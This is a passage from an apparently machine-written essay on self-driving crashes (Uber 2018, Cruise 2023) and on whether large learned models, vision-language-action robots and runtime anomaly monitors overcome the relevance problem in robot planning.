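Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman crossing the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough to predict movement, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. It didn't predict that she would be in front of the car until the last 1.5 seconds.

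The software had a label for pedestrians, but the NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled this woman as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. The pedestrian was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software now detected an emergency, but it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over.

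After that second, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what harder braking could have achieved from 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of build-up to 5 metres per second cubed, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

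| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No one-second delay, but Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
| No delay, and Uber's later limit on build-up | 23 mph |
| All the braking that the tyres and road allowed, immediately | Stops about 2 metres short |

These estimates ignore the lag in the brakes and assume that Uber kept its limit on how hard the car could brake. They suggest that removing the one-second delay would have done little unless Uber had relaxed its other limits too. The misreading used up far more distance than the delay, because the car travelled over 80 metres between first detecting the woman and recognising the emergency.

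Two simulations support this, although both came from companies with an interest in the result. Volvo simulated its factory braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Assuming perfect sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

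The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator rather than the software. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. She had looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

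Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, software in a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, misjudged what had happened to a pedestrian, although it had correctly labelled her and tracked her for more than half a minute. Cruise (2024) released a report on the incident that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

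The woman was crossing a street against the signal. She walked across the lane of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

The software had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that those paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own route. It didn't check whether the Nissan might hit the woman, and that collision soon put her in front of the robotaxi.

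A Cruise car's software stopped tracking a pedestrian steadily 2.0 seconds before the car hit her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was about 6.5 metres from the point where it hit her. The software ordered braking and steering 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an object it no longer recognised as a person, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

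Koopman argues that the car had enough time to avoid her entirely, while Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have. Exponent calculated that the car could avoid her only if the software ordered braking by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact. Any processing delay after that made contact certain, though braking sooner could still have made it less severe. The car had a better opportunity two seconds before she landed, when its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. Exponent doubted that reacting to that collision would have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its own stopping calculation.

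#### From a frontal collision to a side collision

The more serious misreading came at impact. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of all but one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane, according to Exponent's analysis, as quoted by the car news site The Autopian. The software used an inaccurate track that placed her beside the car, so it classified the impact as a side collision.

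This mattered because the software chose the car's next move based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over makes sense after another vehicle scrapes the car's side, but here the woman was underneath the car.

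The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. An error in its map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car therefore moved on to find a better place to stop and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, making one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The car stopped because its software treated this mismatch as a fault, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

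The dragging happened because the software misjudged where the pedestrian was, not because its labels had been unsteady in the previous seconds. Exponent notes that the software responded the same way after hitting a pedestrian or any other object that wasn't a vehicle, so a steadier label would have made no difference.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have one such collision every 10 to 100 weeks. The recall covered 950 units. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still after the October collision.

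California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, and much of its senior leadership left in December. The company ceased operations after General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, according to Cyprus Mail.

### Telling the faults apart

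Both crashes could be described as perception failures, but they involve different faults that need different repairs.

Software cannot describe what is in front of it if it lacks the right category. Uber's software had no category for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The *HomeLoop* tests of 2026 give a rough measure of the effect, since Astra passed three fewer of the 20 tasks when it had only the detector's labels than when it had the images. With only one run of each task, chance could explain that gap. Astra also failed eight tasks with the images, so labels are probably only part of the difficulty.

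Adding a category fixes only the case that somebody has noticed. The new category also needs training examples and a prediction of how that kind of object moves. Otherwise it has the same problem as Uber's "other" category, which gave the system no way to predict where an object would go.

An unstable interpretation changes while the object stays the same. Engineers can find this fault by comparing the log of labels with a recording of the scene. They can fix it by keeping the object's measured positions when its label changes, as Uber did after the crash. This helps even if every label is wrong, because a line through the woman's positions would have led into the car's lane whether the software labeled her a vehicle, a bicycle or neither. However, if one person walks behind a parked van and a different person comes out, a tracker that keeps old positions may join the two into one track with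 a false speed.

The third fault is applying a correct rule to a wrong interpretation of the scene. One can test for it by giving the same rule the right description and checking whether the action becomes right. Cruise's software would have stopped the car if it had recognised the person in front of it, because it had an emergency stop for that situation. Waymo's software had a different fault on flooded roads, since it detected the water and still drove in.

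One crash can involve several of these faults. The Uber software lacked a category and kept changing its labels. In the Cruise crash, poor tracking near the car led the software to misinterpret the scene, which triggered a reasonable rule.

More accurate perception would make errors like Cruise's rarer, but the rule for pulling over can also account for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that blocking a lane unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and driving off with a person underneath does 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. A car that has just hit something, and has recently lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, is unlikely to be that certain. But if the collision detector reports only "side collision", the planner has no probability to compare with the threshold.

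## Whether large learned models supply the missing common sense

Most drivers who lose sight of a pedestrian just in front of the car would stay put without needing a rule for it. Nobody has managed to write down all such knowledge, but a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, images and robot recordings may have picked up much of it. The hope is that such a network can supply a robot's missing common sense and bring up the right piece without searching through a list of facts.

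This hope rests largely on a mechanism called attention. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it processes, it computes a weight for the tokens in view:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the current token, kᵢ is a list computed from token i, and q · kᵢ scores how well the two match. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the result. Training adjusts how the model computes q and k, so the model learns what counts as relevant instead of following a designer's rule. Suppose a model is processing R1's plan to pull the wagon. If the bomb scores 4 and the walls and the wheels score 1 each, the bomb gets 91% of the weight.

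The model still computes a score for every token, much as R2D1 examined every implication, but each score takes only a short multiplication and the hardware computes many of them at once. The knowledge that a wagon carries whatever is on it is spread over the network's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. It doesn't have to be in the input, and it affects the output without a separate search.

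Many irrelevant facts can still outweigh a relevant one. If the input contained 10,000 other facts that each scored 1, the bomb's share would fall to 0.2%, and its score would have to rise to about 12.5 to bring the share back to 91%. Accurate scoring therefore matters more as the input grows, though this example is only a rough guide because real models repeat the calculation in many layers.

### Tracking what an action changes

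Large language models can lose track of the effects of even a few simple actions. *ProRAC* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, on puzzles about objects such as blocks, crates and trucks, and found mistakes that match the three classic problems. The models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action didn't affect, or failed to update those it did, which resembles the frame problem. They also missed indirect effects. After moving the top block of a stack to the table, a model might record that this block was clear but not that the block that had been underneath it was now clear too. The models also made up preconditions and then rejected actions that were possible, which the study links to the qualification problem.

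The study's own method, also called ProRAC, has a model work through the actions one at a time. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. Then, in a separate call for each action, it receives the current state and a plain-English description of what each action requires and does, and writes the new state of every object. In a last call, the model answers the question from the final state.

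This method often helped a lot. On questions about the full state of a depot with crates and trucks, GPT-4o got 74% right when it answered directly and 95% with the method. But the method lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score from 58% to 44% on questions about effects in the same depot. It also lowered GPT-4o's score from 80% to 53% on state questions in a domain where the starting description lists every connection between locations. The researchers suspect that the long list made it hard to extract the relevant facts. The 80% and 53% scores are consistent with a test of only 15 or 30 questions, so chance may explain part of that drop.

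When a model writes out every object's state, it can also get any of them wrong at each step. If it gets each update entirely right 98% of the time, it would have the correct state only about 68% of the time after 19 actions, the longest sequence in one of the benchmarks.

The prompt stated the rules for each action, but the models sometimes didn't apply them, so some of these errors weren't due to missing knowledge. However, the puzzles are toy worlds, and much stronger models have appeared since, including Astra from the *HomeLoop* tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

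### A language model that fills gaps for a planner

A designer can limit such mistakes by leaving the logic to a conventional planner and using the language model only to suggest facts that the planner lacks. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HUME.

Suppose someone asks the robot to bring a zero-sugar drink to the table. The robot's world model includes a map of the furniture but no drinks and no property called "zero-sugar". A language model first turns the request into the logical goal that some object is a drink, has zero sugar and is at the table. The program compares this goal with the world model, and the language model then generates hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as "there is a drink in the fridge" and "that drink has zero sugar", each with a condition for checking it.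 The robot has to be at the open fridge to check for the drink and holding the can to check for sugar.

The planner treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. An action normally carries a penalty of 1, but the penalty is 10 if the action involves an object with an unconfirmed hypothesis. Three actions with an unchecked can would add up to 30 instead of 3, so the planner tends to put the check first. It plans as if every check will succeed. If one fails, the language model generates new hypotheses and the planner replans. When Xiao and colleagues tried this task on a real robot, a vision-language model classified the can from the fridge as an ordinary one, and the robot then found the right can on the kitchen island.

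They compared this system with simpler ones in simulated houses that averaged 52 objects and 34 locations. Each planner attempted eight tasks in five houses, three times each, for a total of 120 runs per planner. For both the conventional planner and a language model that did the planning itself, adding hypotheses improved the results, and treating the hypotheses as uncertain improved them further.

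The real robot worked in a home with a kitchen, a living room and a meeting room. Each planner had only 15 runs, three for each of five tasks, but treating hypotheses as uncertain helped again. A robot that treated its guesses as facts could put the first remote control it found into the cabinet, even though the task called for one with a red button. The robot started with a 3D scan and a map of the large furniture, so the home was only partly unfamiliar. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand if the robot dropped something, so the trial tested the planning rather than the whole robot.

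Xiao and colleagues list the assumptions behind HUME. The robot's basic skills, such as grasping and opening doors, must work reliably. The goal must be expressible in logic, and the robot must be able to check it with its sensors. The language model, a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, must produce a correct hypothesis within a limited number of attempts, suggest a suitable check and judge the result from images. Judging the images was a main source of failures. The system could mistake a fish burger for a chicken burger, for example, and a grip from the side could hide the front of the package.

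HUME also depends on the instruction naming whatever concept the world model lacks, and this assumption matters most for the relevance problem. The program finds gaps by comparing the world model with the goal. "Zero-sugar" is part of the request, so the robot checks for it. A request to move a desk lamp doesn't mention a cord or a pitcher, so HUME would probably generate no hypothesis about either. R1 would have the same trouble, because its goal was to get its battery, which doesn't mention a bomb. A stronger language model wouldn't fix this by itself, because the program only requests hypotheses that help reach the goal.

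The system also accepts as true any hypothesis that the language model labels as not needing a check. This saves time but brings back some of the risk that the checks were meant to remove.

### Keeping the record up to date

HUME fills gaps for the current task. A household robot also has to keep its world model correct for months while people move things around. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stores the model as a graph of short facts, such as "the red pen is in Gary's hand". When someone tells the robot that Gary has put the pen on a table, a retrieval program selects the facts that seem related, and GPT-4o lists which facts to delete and which to add. A checker rejects changes that don't fit the format. All other facts stay as they are, as in STRIPS, except that here a language model writes the lists of changes.

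The researchers tested several versions in a simulated household described in text:

| What GPT-4o received | Correct updates | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| No news of any changes | – | 67.5% |
| The whole graph | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Facts from standard retrieval, plus the format check | 92.5% | 85% |
| Facts from a search for the closest matching part of the graph, plus the format check | 98% | 90% |

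GPT-4o did much worse with the whole graph than with the shorter selections, even though the whole graph contained every fact they did. In one case, Jessica had turned off the laundry room light, but the graph still listed it as on after GPT-4o's update, so the robot's next plan included turning it off again. Here the network had trouble finding the relevant facts in its input, and a separate search program removed most of that trouble. The remaining failures usually happened when the search missed something relevant. Newer models may handle long inputs better.

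A second experiment ran a simulated robot with a camera view 20 times on each of five types of household task. The robot completed 75% of its tasks on average when people told it about changes, but 17% when it relied on what it happened to see, and it never succeeded at washing the dishes that way. It would have done better if it had looked for changes, but it couldn't have deduced from common sense that someone had just put another dirty plate in a room out of its view.

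### From images straight to movements

A vision-language-action model needs neither a list of facts nor a separate planner. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. An image encoder turns camera pictures into tokens, and a language model with about 2 billion parameters combines them with the instruction. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, attends to the result and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

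The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in several small steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise a₀ and a movement a that somebody demonstrated:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta

The model learns to use this mixture, the images and the instruction to predict a − a₀, the vector from the noise to the demonstrated movement. If the noise value for a joint is 2 and the demonstrated value is 10, the halfway mixture is 6 and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8.

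The training rewards the network for reproducing the movement, whatever it bases the prediction on. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that if every demonstration of "pick up the soup" follows nearly the same path, a network can predict the path from the instruction alone. Such a network does as well on the training data as one that locates the soup in the picture, so the training does not favor either.

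### Moving the objects, the camera and the words

Researchers can tell these two networks apart by changing the scene. Many use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Recent models often succeed more than 90% of the time on its standard tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying seven factors, including the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction. Some of the changes are mild, such as an instruction that says "grasp" instead of "pick up" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026).

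The rows below show success rates in percent. The first three come from Fei and colleagues, and the last comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested a model on 10,030 variants of the tasks without extra training.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | New layout | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
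| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 |

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds 98.2% of the time on the original tasks and 87.8% across all the variations, compared with 85.7% for π0.5 on the variations. But the model's success rate was only 60.9% with the camera moved and 58.4% with a new layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose high-level planner handles changes in wording, but the model's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

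Part of the drop in performance when the camera moves may be a measurement problem, since a network that has only seen one camera position will misjudge distances from another. Still, the network's behaviour depends heavily on the camera's position, which doesn't change what the robot should do. Moving the objects can reveal the opposite mistake, in which the robot carries on as if nothing relevant had changed.

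*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested for this by moving the objects or changing the task. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard tests but nearly collapsed on these. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) explains that an average over all the changes can hide the collapse. OpenVLA has a total score of 0.52 on the benchmark's leaderboard, although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Its points came from the other tests, including those that change only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording, where a memorised movement still works. The leaderboard is also flawed because its scores for changed tasks depend on which instruction the model received. π0.5 averages 0.01 on changed tasks on the leaderboard, but 0.26 in an independent re-evaluation that used the instruction from the changed task's own file.

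Chen and colleagues labelled what the robot did in 381 runs of π0.5 under changed conditions. In 69% of them, it followed a movement it had learned for the original task or another one, or a mixture of the two. In 27% it did what the changed task required, or nearly so, and in only 4% were its movements incoherent. GR00T-N1.7, a model from Nvidia, behaved similarly, with 73% familiar movements and 14% right or nearly right. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them a little. Each time, π0.5 adjusted the arm to the shift but reached for the wrong object, the one in the familiar place.

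The two research groups disagree about what the instruction does. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. They concluded that models tend to ignore language completely. Chen and colleagues found that when they changed the object in an instruction, π0.5 often performed another task it had learned in training. They argue that the model does use the words, but to select a memorised movement. Chen and colleagues' explanation fits more of the evidence. In most LIBERO tasks, the scene alone identifies the task, so even a model that normally uses the words can succeed with a blank instruction.

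### Training on the missing cases

More demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on between 25% and 100% of the original data, and its success rate with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below its success rate on the familiar ones. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement, mostly by mirroring scenes, and trained the model on each original together with its counterpart. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in each training set, success at positions the robot hadn't seen rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40.

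The added scenes also have to look different. In an early version, the researchers mirrored one group of scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The network could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had no clear visual cue to use instead.

Singh and Kanjilal, of the company Ragento, varied the training data even more by placing objects at random, moving tasks to other rooms and tables, and rewording the instructions. They also gave the action model an explicit list of objects and their positions. Their model averaged 0.55 on moved objects and changed tasks, compared with at most 0.11 for six earlier models on the leaderboard. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the images correct, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%,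 which shows that the model relied on the list.

This model has 0.21 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as π0.5, and far less general knowledge. Varied training seems to matter more than broad knowledge on these tests. The model did worst on long tasks with objects whose appearance had changed, and appearance was the one factor Singh and Kanjilal had not varied. They report results from a single training run.

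Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried to teach the robot control model π0.5 the reasons for a movement along with the movement. They used a vision-language model to add short explanations to about 75,000 recorded episodes. Each explanation states what is true now, why it matters, what change the next action should cause and what to avoid. At first, π0.5's predictions barely changed even when an explanation contradicted the demonstrated action. They therefore replaced about 5% of the explanations with false ones and penalised π0.5 for producing the demonstrated movement anyway.

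The complete method raised π0.5's success rate by 46.8 percentage points on a simulated test of reasoning and by 82.2 points on real robots, so the original π0.5 succeeded in at most 17.8% of the real trials. The explanations came from recordings of successful episodes, so the labelling model could pick out the relevant facts with hindsight, whereas a robot has to pick them out before it acts. The gains suggest that some of this skill carries over to new tasks, but they aren't evidence that the robot would notice a kind of danger absent from the recordings.

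### A slow model and a fast controller

Large models are slow compared with the loops that control a robot's motors. The robot must either keep stopping to wait for the model's answers or act on outdated information. Designers therefore often pair a large model with a faster controller.

*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot whose parts run at three speeds. A vision-language model makes the overall plan only when the robot needs a new one. A vision-language-action model produces a chunk of actions twice a second, and the motor controller runs 200 times a second, so each chunk has to cover 100 controller cycles. *Libra-VLA* has two systems that also run asynchronously, one for coarse decisions and one for fine ones.

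If the model takes the full half-second to compute a chunk of movements, and the chunk lasts another half-second, the last movement is based on a picture that is a second old. A person can walk 1.4 metres in that time. The half-second comes from the design setting of two runs per second, not from a measured delay. Zhao and colleagues note that the response time of large models varies, so the picture may sometimes be older.

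The split also puts knowledge and fast reaction in different parts of the system. In the lamp example, the knowledge that a snagged cord can drag a pitcher off the table would be in one of the slow models. The controller could react to the extra pull on the arm within a few hundredths of a second, but it contains nothing about cords or pitchers. It could stop whenever the force is higher than expected, but a limit low enough to save the pitcher would also make it stop whenever a drawer was stiff.

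Better training and smaller inputs can reduce the delay. After training with explanations, π0.5 matched its original performance with a tenth of the flow-matching steps. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, retrieving the relevant facts and planning with them was on average 12.5 times faster than planning with the whole graph. Tests that leave out the delay, as *HomeLoop*'s did, make slow models look better than they are.

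### Whether training dissolves the relevance problem

One side argues that training removes the relevance problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as one for classical AI, which has to capture open-ended, context-dependent relevance in sentence-like representations. A neural network doesn't need to store sentences. Training shapes its attention so that the same word gets a different weight in a different context. No designer has to list the contexts first, which avoids Dreyfus's regress. HUME gives this argument some support, because its language model suggested looking for a drink in the fridge and heating a burger in the microwave, although nobody had written a rule for either.

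The other side replies that training moves the problem to the data. Designers no longer have to list the relevant facts, but they have to choose which relevant variations the data covers. If they vary the positions of objects but not their appearance, the robot copes with new positions and struggles with new appearances. They can't cover every variation, just as nobody could list every condition for crossing a river in a rowboat.

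A broader objection is that the problem arises for neural networks whatever their training data. The encyclopedia says this can be argued, citing Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010). One such argument is that any system with a lot of knowledge has to apply the right part of it to each decision, whether it stores the knowledge as sentences or as numbers in a network. GPT-4o's trouble with the whole graph is an example, because every fact it needed was in the input. Fodor's point that anything might turn out to be relevant also doesn't depend on how the facts are stored.

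The coverage view best explains the results for robot models trained on LIBERO. It predicts that more of the same data won't help but the right variations will, and Chen and colleagues found both. But LIBERO is a hard test for the opposing view, because training on 50 near-identical demonstrations per task may make a network stop using general knowledge it already had. A model trained on data from thousands of real homes might behave differently. The evidence that language models lose track of relevant facts is weaker, because it comes from models released in 2024.

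Future tests could distinguish between the three positions. If training dissolves the problem, a robot should do nearly as well as usual when testers change something its training never varied. The testers would have to be outsiders who choose the changes after training ends. If success depends on what the training covered, it should rise only for the factors the designers varied and for similar ones. If the problem arises for networks in general, performance should get worse as the number of irrelevant facts in the input increases, even when the training covered every kind of fact.

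Success would be hard to interpret, though, because a critic could always say that the training data must have contained something similar, and internet-scale data is too large to rule that out. To get around this, researchers could show a model a picture of the lamp's snagged cord, ask what will happen if someone moves the lamp, and then have the same model control the arm. If the model can't answer, it lacks the knowledge, and more data may help. If it answers correctly but the arm still pulls the pitcher off the table, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it to control the arm, which is the relevance problem in its original form.

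## Noticing that the model no longer fits and falling back safely

A robot that has overlooked something can still limit the damage if it notices in time. When the arm starts to lift the lamp, the cord tightens and the pitcher slides, and neither would happen if the robot's model were right. In execution monitoring, the robot predicts what it should observe after an action and compares the prediction with its sensor readings while the plan is running. If they don't match, it looks for an explanation, corrects its model and makes a new plan.

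Thielscher's logic of robot knowledge could not handle observations that contradicted what the robot expected. If a robot found no cup where it had left one, the logic gave it no possible states. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) described a robot that could recover from such surprises.

### Explaining a failed delivery

The robot carried things between offices. Its designers gave each action two sorts of condition. In simplified form, the rule for delivering object o to person p is

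Deliver(o,p) is possible ↔ Carries(o,p) ∧ InOfficeOf(p) ∧ ¬Ab(Traceable(p)) ∧ ¬Ab(NotLost(o))

The robot has to confirm that it is carrying the object and is in the right office. It assumes that the person isn't missing and the object isn't lost, and considers those two abnormal conditions only if the delivery fails. McCarthy's defaults let a robot act without checking every obstacle, and here the robot also uses the same list of obstacles to explain a failure.

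In one demonstration, Axel gave the robot one book for Steffen and another for Sylvia. Steffen took the wrong one, but the robot couldn't sense what was in its tray and drove on. An obstacle blocked the direct door to Sylvia's room, so the robot recorded the door as unreachable and went round by the corridor. Then Sylvia refused the book. Given the robot's history, either her book had got lost or someone had taken the wrong one earlier. The robot preferred the second explanation because both books had been in the tray when it visited Steffen. It therefore corrected its belief that the delivery to Steffen had succeeded, drove back to him and exchanged the books.

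The robot also timestamped each observation of a door and deleted the observation after a fixed period, long enough to drive to the far end of the hallway and back. Without this time limit, it might treat a door as closed forever, find no route and never set off.

Every explanation has to come from the designers' list, though. The designers can add a last-resort entry for inexplicable failures, but that entry doesn't identify what to repair. Fichtner and colleagues admit that ranking the explanations in advance takes a lot of speculation. They tested the robot in a building with a known layout, and they report example runs but no success rates.

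### A robot that planned on assumptions

In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds* (2015), Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues started their robot Dora in an office building with no map of it and told it to find a magazine. Dora couldn't plan a route to a room it didn't know about, so its planner could put assumptions at the start of a plan. In one run it assumed that an unexplored opening led to a meeting room, with a probability of 0.3, and that the meeting room contained a magazine, with a probability of 0.8, which gave a probability of 0.24 that both were true.

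The planner looks for the plan π with the lowest value of

c(π) = Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) R

Here c(aᵢ) is the cost of step i, ρ(aᵢ) is the probability that the step succeeds, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. The plan above has a cost of 207, nearly all of it for the visual search. If the reward were 1,000, the plan would score 207 + 0.76 × 1,000 = 967. Dora could instead assume that it was already in a meeting room, which had a probability of 0.24, and search there. The chance of success would then be 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, and the score would be 205 + 0.808 × 1,000 = 1,013. The first plan has the lower score, so Dora heads for the opening.

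Unlike a closed-world assumption, which is built into the whole model, Dora's assumptions are separate entries that it can drop. If the opening leads to another part of the same room, Dora replans. If it runs out of promising places, it declares failure and looks for further assumptions that would explain why the search failed. For example, meeting rooms may have containers, and the magazine may be inside one. Dora then tries to find a person to ask.

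Hanheide and colleagues ran five experiments:

| Task | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Explore and map the whole area | 7 | 7 |
| Work out what type each room is | 6 | 6 |
| Find the magazine | 21 | 11 |
| Explain why a search failed | 7 | 6 |
| Check an explanation by asking a person | 2 | 1 |

The rows add up to 43 runs, although the paper's stated total is 46. Dora found the magazine in 7 of 14 runs when it was in the meeting room, as expected, and in 4 of 7 when it was in an office, where Dora gave it a probability of about 5%. So a wrong assumption didn't obviously lower the success rate, though the samples are small. A successful search took about 22 minutes on average.

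Of the ten failed searches, two ended with a flat battery and three with perception errors. In the other five, Dora stood still for five minutes because replanning took too long when it was very unsure about the room types. R2D1 had a similar problem, as it was still thinking while time ran out.

In those seven runs, the researchers had hidden the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room. Dora found an explanation in six of them, but its preferred explanation was that something in the meeting room was hiding the magazine in only two. In the other four, it preferred a blocked route or concluded that there was no magazine. All of these explanations fitted what Dora had observed, so it needed to ask someone before relying on any of them.

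### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Dora and the delivery robot could notice a mismatch because their plans predicted particular observations. A vision-language-action model may output movements without such predictions, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks whether the robot's assumptions still hold.

One kind of monitor scores how much the current input differs from the training data. *RC-NF* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from successful demonstrations how a robot and the objects around it normally move. During operation, it estimates how probable the current movement is and gives improbable movements a high anomaly score. Designers don't have to list the possible failures first, which they had to do for the delivery robot.

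They do have to choose the score that triggers the alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets this threshold from successful runs alone. The researchers record the highest score in each run and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the runs, such as 5%, would have triggered the alarm.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines two measures of such a monitor. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm goes off at any point. The detection time is the average time the monitor takes to raise the alarm in the failed runs it detects. Because this average leaves out missed failures, a monitor that caught only one failure in ten, but caught it quickly, would have a short detection time. The share of failures detected therefore has to be reported as well.

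A high score means that something is unfamiliar, not necessarily dangerous. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) tested a monitor on harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background, and on real failures, such as a spilled cup, both of which can raise the score. The researchers therefore used a vision-language model to check whether the robot was actually failing each time the monitor raised an alarm. This removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

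The same difficulty appears outside robotics. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two standard tests for changed data to business records from around the COVID-19 pandemic. The tests detected a change in every prediction task, but they couldn't distinguish the tasks where predictions had become unreliable from those where they still worked.

### Asking whether a scene makes sense

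A robot can misjudge what a scene calls for even when every object in it is familiar. Such cases are called semantic anomalies. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the example of a car that brakes for a stop sign on a billboard. The car has encountered many stop signs and billboards, so an unfamiliarity score may stay low.

A language or vision-language model can help because it has general knowledge about billboards. The monitor prompts the model with an image or description of the scene to check whether anything is odd or whether the robot's planned action makes sense. *RC-NF* notes that such models need several seconds to reason through a scene, which is often too long to prevent an accident.

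*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast monitor with a slow one for a self-steering boat. The fast monitor compares the camera image with earlier experience, and the slow one, a vision-language model, analyzes the scene only after an alarm. In a small test, the fast monitor detected every anomaly and had a false-alarm rate of about 4%. But an anomaly that the fast monitor misses never reaches the slow one, and the fast monitor could miss a strange arrangement of familiar objects.

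### Asking for help when several options remain

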